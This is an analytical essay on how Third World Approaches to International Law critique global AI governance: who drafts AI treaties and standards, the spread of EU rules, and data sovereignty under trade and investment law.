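# Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) as a critique of global AI governance

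## What Third World Approaches to International Law are and who applies them to AI

Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) is a school of legal scholarship that studies how international law has created and preserved the subordination of formerly colonised peoples. International law is the body of rules that states make with one another, partly through written treaties and partly through custom, meaning long practice that states come to regard as binding. TWAIL scholars dispute the conventional view that these rules are neutral among states. They hold that European empires shaped many of the rules to govern and dispossess other peoples, and that the rules kept working in much the same way after the colonies became independent. Since about 2020, a few of these scholars have applied the argument to digital technology and, more recently, to artificial intelligence, examining who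 writes the rules, who profits from the data, and whose labour companies use.

In TWAIL, "Third World" is a political term. Luis Eslava, in Critical Legal Thinking's *TWAIL Coordinates* (2019), traces it to the countries that joined neither the Western nor the communist bloc in the mid-twentieth century, and suggests that "most of the world" is now a better description. Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, in the *Introduction* to a 50-chapter research handbook on TWAIL (2025), start from the states that emerged from colonialism, but add that the Third World is a project rather than a place, so people anywhere can contribute to it. Many authors use "Global South" to mean the same thing, and neither term has a fixed list of countries.

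### Two generations of jurists

The tradition began before it was called TWAIL. In 1955, delegates from 29 African and Asian countries met at Bandung in Indonesia, condemned colonialism in all its forms and called for an international order in which the new states would be equals. Over the next two decades, jurists including R. P. Anand of India, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, T. O. Elias of Nigeria and Georges Abi-Saab of Egypt tried to turn that vision into law. Many of this generation served their governments as ministers or ambassadors, and Bedjaoui and Elias sat on the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states.

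They won formal recognition of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the principle that peoples and states control the natural wealth in their territory, in UN General Assembly resolution 1803 of 1962. The larger campaign of the 1970s, for a "New International Economic Order", sought to rewrite the rules of trade, investment and finance in favour of poorer countries. It failed, as Western governments fought it and the oil and debt crises of the 1970s and 1980s weakened the countries behind it.

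In spring 1996, graduate students at Harvard Law School began to discuss whether a Third World approach to international law was feasible, and the school hosted the first conference in March 1997. The timing helps explain their interest, since communism had collapsed in Europe, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had recently opened, and many international lawyers treated decolonisation as complete. Antony Anghie and B. S. Chimni, two leading scholars of the new network, later called the older jurists TWAIL I and their own generation TWAIL II.

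The older jurists tended to see colonial rule as a misuse of an otherwise sound body of law, and they expected the new states, by then a majority in the UN, to correct this. Their successors had watched that attempt fail and suspected that the law itself was at fault. They also trusted the Third World state much less. By the 1990s many post-colonial governments were using violence against their own minorities and critics, often under security laws adapted from colonial ones, so TWAIL II authors write about peasants, workers, women and Indigenous peoples as well as about governments. Beyond this the school has no agreed doctrine. In *TWAIL*, a short history of the network, Gathii (2011) stresses that its members never tried to produce a single authoritative text.

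### Anghie on sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its legal equality with other states. In the conventional account, which usually starts with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, Europeans developed the idea among themselves and then extended it beyond Europe, until decolonisation gave the former colonies states of their own. In this account, empire was a regrettable episode that international law has left behind.

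Anghie puts the colonial encounter at the beginning of international law, most fully in his 2004 book *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*. He starts with Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian whom many regard as a founder of the field. Vitoria had to work out what law could bind both Spaniards and the peoples of the Americas, who shared neither a ruler nor a religion. He granted that the Indians owned their land and were rational, but argued that because they were rational, a universal law bound them too. That law gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade among the Indians. If they resisted, they broke the law, and Spain could lawfully make war on them and conquer them.

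In the nineteenth century, European jurists held that only "civilised" states were fully sovereign. Anghie argues that they defined sovereignty in terms that excluded African and Asian societies, which made the doctrine itself an instrument of conquest. He calls the recurring pattern in such cases the "dynamic of difference". Lawyers identify a gap between a "civilised" and an "uncivilised" society and devise techniques to close it, but the gap never fully closes, so they call for more techniques. Later officials may speak of development or good governance instead of civilisation and still follow the same pattern. Independence did not end the pattern either, because the new states entered a legal system whose basic concepts this history had already shaped.

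If Anghie is right, removing the imperial part of international law, as the older jurists hoped to do, looks much harder. But the claim that this history continues today needs its own evidence. Evidence about Vitoria cannot show that a trade agreement or an AI treaty of the 2020s subordinates anyone; that requires tracing the effects of the particular rule. Sovereignty also complicates the theory, since colonised peoples adopted the same concept as their main legal defence, and some TWAIL authors now invoke it again to defend control over data.

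### Chimni on recolonisation

Chimni's "Third World Approaches to International Law: A Manifesto" (2006) focuses more on institutions. Chimni warns of "recolonisation", and the argument centres on who controls economic policy.

At independence, a government gained the power to set its own tariffs, patent law and terms for foreign companies. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of that power moved to international institutions. Countries that joined the WTO accepted common trade rules and a binding procedure for disputes, and those that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank accepted conditions on how they ran their economies. Chimni observed in the 1990s that the WTO would bring what used to be sovereign economic space under international surveillance, both when a government makes policy and when it carries it out.

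The other half of the argument concerns property. WTO members must protect patents and copyrights to a common minimum standard, although developing countries had opposed putting intellectual property into the WTO at all. In bilateral investment treaties, two states promise to protect each other's investors. Both states have the same rights on paper, but a poor country has few investors abroad to protect. These treaties often let a foreign company sue the host government before arbitrators, while the government generally cannot use the treaty to sue the company. Arbitrators have ordered governments to pay millions and sometimes billions of dollars.

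A state in this position keeps its flag, its UN seat and its formal equality, but loses much of its choice over the matters that independence should have secured. An obvious objection is that these governments consented, since no army made them join the WTO and they signed investment treaties in the hope of attracting capital. TWAIL scholars answer that governments in debt, with no rival economic model available, had little real alternative. That answer seems stronger for a government negotiating an emergency loan than for one that signed an investment treaty in an ordinary year. Still, Chimni's argument is easier to apply to AI than Anghie's because it concerns clauses and institutions that a lawyer can check. For example, a lawyer can determine whether a given treaty stops a government from keeping data within its borders.

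### Changing the law from inside

Some TWAIL writers call international law illegitimate and predatory, but most of them want to change it and keep using it. Chimni places the school between liberal utopianism and left-wing pessimism. Anghie and colleagues recall that Abi-Saab compared work in international law to operating behind enemy lines, where the lawyer works on ground the other side controls without having joined that side. Several TWAIL scholars have served as UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on human rights.

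They can also point to the International Court of Justice's 2019 advisory opinion that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should give up the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. In a separate opinion, Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade cited a volume of essays on Bandung by TWAIL scholars and their colleagues. Eslava takes this as confirmation of the school's growing influence, but one citation is weak evidence of that. The case is better evidence that a formerly colonised state can use the court and the law of self-determination to some effect, because Britain later announced that it would cede sovereignty, though on contested terms that keep the military base on Diego Garcia in operation.

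TWAIL has its own problem of representation, which is relevant to its authors' objection that AI policy leaves out Southern voices. Anghie and colleagues concede that, with a few exceptions, the school's most prominent work comes from scholars who trained or live in the Global North, and they deny that TWAIL authors represent the Third World.

### TWAIL authors on data and AI

Gathii estimates that TWAIL authors have produced more than 400 articles, books and chapters since 1997. Few of these works concern digital technology, and the handbook's introduction does not mention AI. TWAIL authors who write about AI criticize mainstream AI governance, which here means work on AI rules by states, international bodies, policy institutes and AI companies within existing international institutions.

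Gunjan Chawla, who led the technology and national security team at a research centre of National Law University Delhi, made an early attempt at the digital side of the subject in *TRILA in the Shadow of ‘National Security’* (Afronomicslaw, 2020). The blog post is about teaching the law of cyberspace and does not deal with AI. Its central idea is "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon. The American general Charles Dunlap popularised a definition of lawfare as a substitute for military means, and on that view mostly the weak use it. Chawla prefers the account of the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, who define lawfare as political coercion through legal instruments and see the colonial state as its main user. Chawla thinks Third World governments should learn to use it too.

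Chawla also had students read Chimni's criticism of customary law as a profoundly undemocratic source of rules and apply it to the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how existing law governs cyber operations. The post also discusses India, whose government asserts sovereignty in cyberspace amid talk of "data colonialism", the claim that taking data from people and countries for profit elsewhere continues colonial extraction. Chawla writes that in practice the government uses that sovereignty against its own citizens more than against any outside power. The same concern applies to any proposal to protect the Third World by giving its governments more control of data.

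Two recent articles appeared in the same volume of the school's own journal, the *TWAIL Review*. *Data Free Flow with Trust* (Onnoghen-Theophilus, 2025) extends permanent sovereignty over natural resources to data. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) examines the habit of promoting AI as if it were magic, and connects this rhetoric with empire. It takes up a criticism, which other scholars call "enchanted determinism", that companies that present a technology as both scientific and supernatural can use the mystery to avoid legal or moral responsibility for what it does. *Smoke & Mirrors* is a full-length article on AI, though its main subject is how people talk about the technology.

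Jake Okechukwu Effoduh and Miracle Okumu Mudeyi make the most direct case about AI governance in *TWAILing AI Governance* (2025), a short essay in the journal's online series. They find "coloniality", meaning the persistence of colonial patterns of power and knowledge after formal colonial rule has ended, in the rules, data and labour behind AI systems. The essay covers trade, investment, intellectual property, labour and algorithmic bias within a few pages, and states most of its legal claims without working them through.

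Effoduh returned to the subject with two other co-authors. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot 2024) argues that states have a legal duty to cooperate in closing the gap in AI capacity. The volume is dated 2024, but the footnotes cite a web page visited in November 2025, so the article probably came after the essay. The article draws its idea of justice from TWAIL, the philosopher John Rawls and the capabilities approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be.

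This literature is very small. Of the five pieces, three deal with AI itself, and only the short essay by Effoduh and Mudeyi sets out to apply TWAIL to AI governance as a whole. "The TWAIL critique of AI" therefore refers mostly to that essay and to what the older arguments imply.

### Related work outside the school

Far more writing on colonialism and AI comes from outside TWAIL than from within it, and the two are easy to confuse. Mohamed, Png and Isaac's *Decolonial AI* (2020) is a much-cited example. It draws on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial ways of knowing and ruling outlast empire, and it addresses both the people who build AI and those who regulate it. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI Principles. In the part of the article on governance, Mohamed, Png and Isaac worry that as more countries adopt such guidelines, the first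 movers will gain a lasting advantage and developing countries will end up with rules that suit neither their needs nor their means.

Effoduh and Mudeyi make a similar point five years later and link to the article. Mohamed, Png and Isaac need only describe ill-fitting guidelines as a risk, but a TWAIL author writing a legal critique needs to identify the rule or institution that causes the harm and say who could change it.

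Michael Kwet's 2019 article on "digital colonialism", which Effoduh and colleagues cite, also belongs to the wider literature. It is about American power over technology in the Global South. Legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's 2024 argument about corporate imperialism is closer to TWAIL and treats technology companies as imperial actors themselves. Other critical scholars of international law and technology study how databases and algorithms change the way international institutions govern. They share TWAIL's distrust of claims to neutrality but do not necessarily start from colonial history. TWAIL's own boundaries are also loose, and Anghie and colleagues note that some contributors to their own handbook would not call themselves TWAIL scholars.

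## Who writes the rules: AI treaties, European law and technical standards

Effoduh and Mudeyi object first to who drafts the rules on AI. They argue that a handful of powers write the important instruments with little or no input from the Global South, and that African states lack the economic weight to change the agenda and have to adopt the resulting rules. They compare this with colonial legal transplants, in which an empire applied its own codes to societies that had no part in writing them. Britain, for instance, also applied to Kenya and Uganda the penal code it had written for India.

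The argument is strongest when it does not assume that anyone threatened the adopting state. Companies, donors and other legislatures use the earliest rules as their reference, so a government that later drafts its own has to justify each departure and may lose business. The drafters also decide which problems the rules address. Effoduh and Mudeyi think the debate on AI ethics concentrates on privacy and transparency because those worry people in the Global North, and that it neglects colonial stereotypes in algorithms, control over data and the conditions of AI workers. A rule that applies equally to everyone could therefore still favour the states that wrote it to address their own problems.

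In their main factual claim about drafting, Effoduh and Mudeyi write that instruments such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act come from boardrooms in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. This is partly wrong. The OECD is based in Paris and China is not a member, and the AI Act is EU legislation that neither the United States nor China drafted. Their broader point about exclusion is better supported. No African state was among the first to endorse the OECD principles in May 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, then non-members, did endorse them, but endorsing a text is a much smaller role than drafting it.

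The OECD principles are recommendations that a government can decline. The AI Act is binding, but it is the EU's own law, so nobody expects Kenya to have a vote on it. Kenya's exclusion matters only to the extent that the Act has effects in Kenya.

### Two meanings of "technological neutrality"

Effoduh and Mudeyi call technological neutrality a smokescreen that AI developers use to evade accountability. They liken it to colonial doctrines that justified domination in the name of universal law. Anghie describes Vitoria's reasoning in much the same way. Their example is facial recognition. Developers train many systems mostly on lighter-skinned faces, so the systems misidentify darker-skinned people more often, and the police and surveillance agencies that use them reproduce the error. A regulator who treated such a system as a neutral tool would look for misuse by the police and miss the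 fault in the training data.

Lawyers use "technology-neutral" in a different sense, to describe a law that sets duties without naming a particular technique, so that it does not go out of date. The Council of Europe (2025), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, uses the term this way for its convention on AI. Legislators can write such a law because they think AI is biased. In the convention's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) tells governments to consider "power asymmetries that could further widen existing inequalities".

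The criticism is stronger when it concerns neutrality between states. The convention requires every party to have independent oversight of AI with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, whether the party is Norway or a country with very few AI specialists. It does not require richer parties to help pay for this.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is a good test of the charge of exclusion because its drafters wanted it to apply globally. In October 2023, during the negotiations, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital and organisations from Colombia, Georgia, Brazil and Nigeria examined the list of participants. According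 to *The Council of Europe’s AI Treaty* (Global Partners Digital, 2023), Israel and Japan were the only countries from outside Europe and North America that were actively involved. No state from South America, Africa or Southeast Asia was observing, and nearly all the observers from civil society and business were based in Europe or North America.

Latin American participation grew in the last months of the talks. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined by the time they ended in early 2024, and Mexico, a standing observer at the Council of Europe, also took part. In total, the 46 member states, the EU and 11 outside states negotiated the treaty, and none of these states was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The committee already had a consolidated draft when the Latin American latecomers arrived, so they probably had more chance to amend the text than to choose its subject.

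According to the explanatory report, the Council of Europe opened the talks to interested non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. TWAIL scholars are likely to compare this condition to the nineteenth-century test of civilisation, with Europeans again deciding who is fit to help make the law. The comparison is limited, because a human rights organisation can reasonably ask its partners to accept human rights, and a state that stayed away lost neither territory nor legal standing.

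The rule on joining later is harder to defend. States that took part in the drafting may sign, but any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The Council of Europe has announced countries from all over the world will be eligible, but a single party could keep Nigeria or India out. Even after joining, a non-European party would have less power than a European one, because only Council of Europe members sit on the Committee of Ministers, which approves amendments. However, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

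The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026, the Treaty Database, a Dutch government register, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Uruguay signed in September 2025, while Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had not signed. A Council of Europe brochure nonetheless promotes the convention as a global framework already in place.

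This record supports about half of Effoduh and Mudeyi's argument. African governments had no part in the talks, but nobody has forced them to adopt the treaty, and most of the Latin American governments that helped negotiate it have stayed out. Pressure to join could still build. As Global Partners Digital points out, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, from the early 2000s, had 68 parties by 2023, including states from every inhabited continent. Many of the non-European parties joined after other states had written the text.

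The treaty's gaps are relevant to the other charge, that Northern priorities determine the content. Governments need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply them directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Global Partners Digital's *The world’s first treaty on AI* (2024) warns that these other measures could mean non-binding codes. It also cites leaks and press reports that the United States led the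 opposition to covering companies directly.

The convention leaves large gaps for countries that buy most of their AI from foreign companies or supply the labour behind it. According to its explanatory report, it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. In 2023, Global Partners Digital and its partners asked for provisions to protect workers, since AI companies outsource jobs such as content moderation to poorer countries, but the final text has no article on labour conditions.

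The same groups also wanted the treaty to place international human rights law clearly above national law, so that governments could not use domestic interpretations to escape their obligations. They were asking for stricter universal rules and a say in writing them, which fits poorly with a general suspicion of universal rules.

Effoduh and Mudeyi propose a treaty that would redistribute authority over AI governance and give Southern states equitable representation in the bodies that set standards. They see an opportunity in what they describe as a UN call for an AI treaty, although the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact provides for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, not treaty negotiations. They do not explain how the treaty would redistribute authority. The Council of Europe's example suggests some minimum terms: any state could join the drafting from the start, later members would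 not need the consent of earlier ones, and all parties would decide on amendments together. Even then, a government without AI specialists would struggle to use its vote well, and the states that host the leading AI companies could refuse to join.

### How European rules spread

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties on uses such as hiring, credit and healthcare. Supporters hope for a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people use the term loosely for several different processes. The differences matter for the TWAIL argument because some of these processes leave foreign governments and companies much more choice than others.

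The EU AI Act affects other countries most directly by covering organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI systems or are affected by the output. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, includes Egypt partly because of its outsourcing industry. An Egyptian company that used AI to screen job applicants for a German client could well have to comply, whatever Egyptian law required.

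Market access spreads EU rules less directly. Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that a company may apply the EU standard everywhere because a separate product for Europe would cost more, and that other legislatures may use the EU law as a template. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) connects the two, predicting that Guatemalan exporters will comply to keep their European customers and then lobby their own government to impose the same costs on domestic competitors. The forecast is plausible but does not show that any Guatemalan company has done so.

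Aid and data transfers have mattered more in privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that country's protection "essentially equivalent". ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) counts 16 such findings, only two of them for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. Kenya, India and South Africa had passed GDPR-style laws without receiving one. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later presented the law as a model. This is probably the best evidence for the TWAIL argument in the debate on European rules, since the Commission alone decides whether a country has adapted enough, and a country can take on the burden of adapting without gaining free data transfers.

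The AI Act has not spread in the same way so far. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% of them had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act in their disclosures. Of the companies citing the Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, which is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Roughly nine-tenths of these are in North America, Asia and European countries outside the EU, which leaves around ten at most for Africa, Latin America and everywhere else.

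Hajdari also writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but some of them must have one, because the Act also applies outside Europe. Their disclosures therefore don't show how many are imitating the EU by choice. A company may also mention the Act without having changed its conduct.

Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. Anda Bologa, in CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the European model, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024 after industry had weakened some of its provisions. South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy pre-launch inspections and capped fines at about €21,000. Crum thinks selective borrowing suits AI because regulators everywhere are unsure what works and can learn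 from one another. This argument fits South Korea, which has the expertise to pick and choose, better than it fits a government with a handful of officials working on AI.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) contradicts Bologa, describing European and OECD frameworks as gaining momentum without most Southern countries. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a framework can shape the vocabulary of national strategies, and even the definition of AI, without its binding rules spreading. The Council of Europe took its treaty's definition of an AI system from the OECD, partly to harmonise terms between countries.

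The Act's own revision may be a better case of unequal influence. According to Crum, pressure from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause by August 2025. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The US had not drafted the Act but evidently had ways to press the EU over it. It is hard to imagine Peru or Kenya, whose companies may also have to comply with it, exerting similar pressure.

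### Two other charges of empire

Barry Appleton, a law professor in New York, extends the complaint beyond Europe in *Algorithmic Empire and the New Digital Colonialism* (2025). He argues that the United States, the EU and China each build their own model of regulation into technical systems that operate far outside their territory. The American model is market-led, the European one rights-based and the Chinese one state-centred. He calls the result an "algorithmic empire", in which a few jurisdictions set the rules and the others comply. Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires* distinguishes the same three models but, as Crum notes, is optimistic about the European one, whereas Appleton argues that even a model that protects rights can reduce another country's freedom to choose.

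A government might depend on American companies' terms of service without ever copying an American statute. The debate on the Brussels effect can obscure this by making Europe look like the only power that exports rules. Appleton wants states to secure authority over AI in their constitutions, keep room for domestic policy in trade agreements and build up their institutions. These are tasks for individual governments, whereas Effoduh and Mudeyi put more hope in a new treaty and cooperation among Southern states.

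ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, makes a charge that sounds even closer to TWAIL. The report by its Center for Data Innovation calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism" and compares it with the military power of Europe's colonial past. It says the EU uses market access, trade and investment to impose rules on countries that had no voice in them. TWAIL scholars could agree with much of that description, but ITIF proposes very different remedies. It wants flexible, "innovation-friendly" rules and free movement of data, while Effoduh and Mudeyi welcome laws that keep data within a country. They also praise the GDPR as a precedent for strict protection and want the Global South to go further.

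ITIF's evidence of harm is weaker than its account of pressure. It attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so copying it cannot explain what happened in most of that period. ITIF also objects that only two of the first 17 very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act were European. Most of the others were American, so this complaint concerns large American companies more than firms in Nairobi or Lagos. Two critics can agree that a country had no say in a rule and still disagree about whether the rule is good for it. TWAIL scholars who object to who writes the rules therefore also need to argue for what Southern countries should want from AI law.

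### Technical standards

Laws on AI leave many practical questions to technical standards, such as how a company should document risks or test a system for bias. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. Participating members commit to active work and can vote, while observing members can read documents, attend meetings and comment but do not vote in the committee. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. A draft standard passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

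China and India are participating members, and a country needs no invitation from the others to become one. Formally, this is far more open than the Council of Europe's treaty. The inequality lies mostly in the drafting, which is done by expert groups whose members usually have their time and travel paid for by their employers. A country that cannot afford to send experts votes on a text that other countries' companies have largely written. Voluntary standards can also become hard to avoid, since World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. Effoduh and Mudeyi's demand for equitable representation is most practical here, but meeting it would require money to send engineers as well as seats for them.

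### Autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for years in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. A TWAIL reading of the talks would stress that a few advanced militaries develop the weapons, that people in the Global South may be especially likely to face them, and that consensus lets those militaries block limits on their own conduct. But governments in the Global South disagree about a binding treaty. Many in Latin America and Africa want one, whereas India has called one premature and in December 2023 was one of four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international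 rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

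## Who controls data and labour: sovereignty, trade and investment law

A government could have an equal vote on every AI treaty and still have little control over how AI companies use its people's data and labour. TWAIL authors blame this partly on rules that predate today's AI, especially those on trade, investment and intellectual property. Onnoghen-Theophilus makes the most specific argument about data, against "Data Free Flow with Trust", a policy programme that Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe proposed in 2019 and the OECD is now developing. The programme favours moving data across borders under shared safeguards for matters such as privacy and security.

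The argument has four steps:

1. Data is like a natural resource found in a nation's territory.
2. Under UN General Assembly resolution 1803, peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over such resources, so the collection and transfer of data should serve their development.
3. Free data flows under universal rules currently benefit the Global North more, because it has the technology, institutions and skills to use the data.
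4. Developing countries should therefore write their own data laws and join digital economy agreements, which are treaties devoted to digital trade, instead of subscribing to Data Free Flow with Trust.

### Data as a natural resource

In 2019 India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, described data as a sovereign asset, according to Aaronson's *Data is disruptive* (2021). Effoduh and Mudeyi call data the new oil and compare its collection with the colonial export of raw materials.

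Data extraction differs from mineral extraction in what the country loses. A company that copies Zambian crop records leaves them in Zambia, whereas exporting copper reduces the country's supply. As Maciel (2026) explains in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, people can reuse data indefinitely, and datasets often become more valuable when combined. A country can still lose a commercial advantage, such as the chance to build a product first or to charge for access. How much it loses depends on whether anyone in the country had the means to use the data.

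Data also has to be created, and somebody decides what an app or sensor records and in what form. Fisher and Streinz call the ability to make these decisions the "power to datafy" in *Confronting Data Inequality*, an article from the wider literature on data law. They argue that unequal control over data results from unequal control over the infrastructure that generates, stores and processes it. If they are right, a government that gained legal title to existing datasets would still depend on whoever runs the cloud servers and platforms.

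Extending permanent sovereignty from natural resources to data is also legally difficult. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1803 (XVII)*, adopted in December 1962 by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions, says that nations must use their sovereignty over resources for their own development and for "the well-being of the people". Such a resolution does not bind states by itself, though many lawyers regard permanent sovereignty over natural resources as part of customary law. A lawyer would have to show that states generally accept extending this custom to data, and states' trade agreements suggest that many do not.

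The resolution also protects foreign investors. A state that nationalises property must pay appropriate compensation and honour in good faith the investment agreements it freely entered into. TWAIL authors who apply the whole resolution to data would have to accept these duties too, which is in tension with their criticism of investment treaties.

It is also unclear who would hold the right. The resolution gives it to "peoples and nations", and international lawyers now often count Indigenous peoples among them. *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2022) calls for Indigenous peoples to have an equally sovereign role in leadership. In New Zealand, the Supreme Court has recognised Māori custom as part of the common law, which Maciel sees as a legal basis for Māori sovereignty over their data. Privacy laws, by contrast, give rights to individuals. Data can also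 concern people in more than one country, as a message between Lagos and Accra does.

### An invented example

Suppose a Californian company records 500 speakers of Luo, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. It pays each speaker a small fee, sends the recordings to the United States, trains a speech-recognition model on them and sells the model to banks in Nairobi.

If Kenya has sovereignty over recordings made in its territory, it can keep them in the country, charge for their export or demand a free copy of the model for its universities. It can do any of this even if all 500 speakers want the company to have the recordings. It can also approve the export over their objections and keep the money. The company might avoid Kenya's terms by recording people in Tanzania, unless the two governments agree on a common policy.

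Privacy law gives each speaker more say in the decision. According to *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026), Kenya allows personal data to leave the country if the company provides appropriate safeguards, the data commissioner has found the destination's protection adequate, the transfer is necessary for certain purposes, or the person consents. But a speaker who refused to be recorded could not stop the other 499 from agreeing, and those who agreed would have no automatic claim to a share of the profits.

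Under community control, a body representing Luo speakers would set the terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, licenses its language data on condition that its use benefits Māori. A Luo body could likewise demand free access to the model for local schools, or turn down a sale that individual speakers would have accepted. But it would need to show that it represented speakers in both countries, and without legislation it could bind only those who had signed a contract with it.

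Onnoghen-Theophilus wants data to benefit both the state and its peoples. In the Luo case, a rule that strengthens the state's control can weaken that of the speakers.

### The Osaka declaration

In June 2019, G20 leaders issued a joint declaration in Osaka in which they mentioned Data Free Flow with Trust in cautious terms and said that domestic and international legal frameworks should be respected. India, Indonesia and South Africa accepted this text but refused to sign a separate Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy, which launched the "Osaka Track" for making international rules on data flows and electronic commerce.

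Kanth (2019), relying largely on unnamed participants, reports in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks* that the three governments objected to a self-selected group of countries bypassing the World Trade Organization's practice of deciding by consensus. Kanth also reports that many developing countries feared losing the freedom to build up their own digital industries. Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* adds that the programme could undermine laws, such as India's, that keep data within a country. Anya (2019) cites data protection as Indonesia's reason for abstaining in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns*. These objections do not amount to a shared doctrine of permanent sovereignty over data, although the concern about industrial policy comes close to Onnoghen-Theophilus's argument.

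In *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20* (2019), Palit notes that China shared many of the three countries' doubts about data flows but joined the e-commerce talks. Palit argues that India, by staying out, gave up a chance to shape the rules in its favour. Later events suggest that India lost less than it seemed to in 2019. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the rules India feared, on data flows, data location and source code, because it wanted more room to regulate technology at home. The text that negotiators announced in 2024 left those rules out, although India had not taken part in the talks.

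### Who gains from free data flows

There is good evidence that the gains are unequal. According to figures collected by Maciel, the United States and China host more than half of the world's largest data centres, and three American companies received 65% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Africa and Latin America's combined share of information technology services exports fell from 3.3% to 2.5% over roughly the past decade. China does not fit a simple division between North and South, but most developing countries clearly start far behind.

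That does not show that free data flows make them poorer, because a country's income can rise even as its share of a growing market falls. The OECD and the WTO estimated in 2025 that if every country combined open data flows with safeguards, global output would rise by 1.77% and output in lower-income economies by over 4%. The estimate does not address who would own the companies that profit. Still, it is not enough for Onnoghen-Theophilus to show that richer countries benefit most.

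Keeping data in the country may not help much either. Maciel points out that most of the value comes from platforms, algorithms and intellectual property, and that data centres employ relatively few highly skilled workers. A company may also leave a small market if the rules make it too expensive to stay, so India can impose conditions that Malawi probably cannot.

The two sides differ less in their practical advice than in their language. Tan (2025), in *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, recommends that governments build on regional agreements and match safeguards to the level of risk. A developing country could do both and still write its own data law.

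### What the recommended agreements contain

The preference for digital economy agreements is the weakest part of Onnoghen-Theophilus's argument, because many of these agreements contain the clauses that opponents of free data flows would want to avoid. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), first signed by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, commits governments to allowing cross-border data transfers for business, including personal data. This commitment is firmer than any in the G20 leaders' declaration.

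Some of these agreements also restrict demands for source code, the instructions programmers write for software. The US–Japan and Australia–Singapore agreements generally bar governments from requiring source code as a condition of market access, with exceptions that include specific investigations. A regulator who wanted to inspect every AI system before its release might therefore breach these rules. DEPA has no such clause, so a country that followed Onnoghen-Theophilus's advice would need to choose its agreement carefully.

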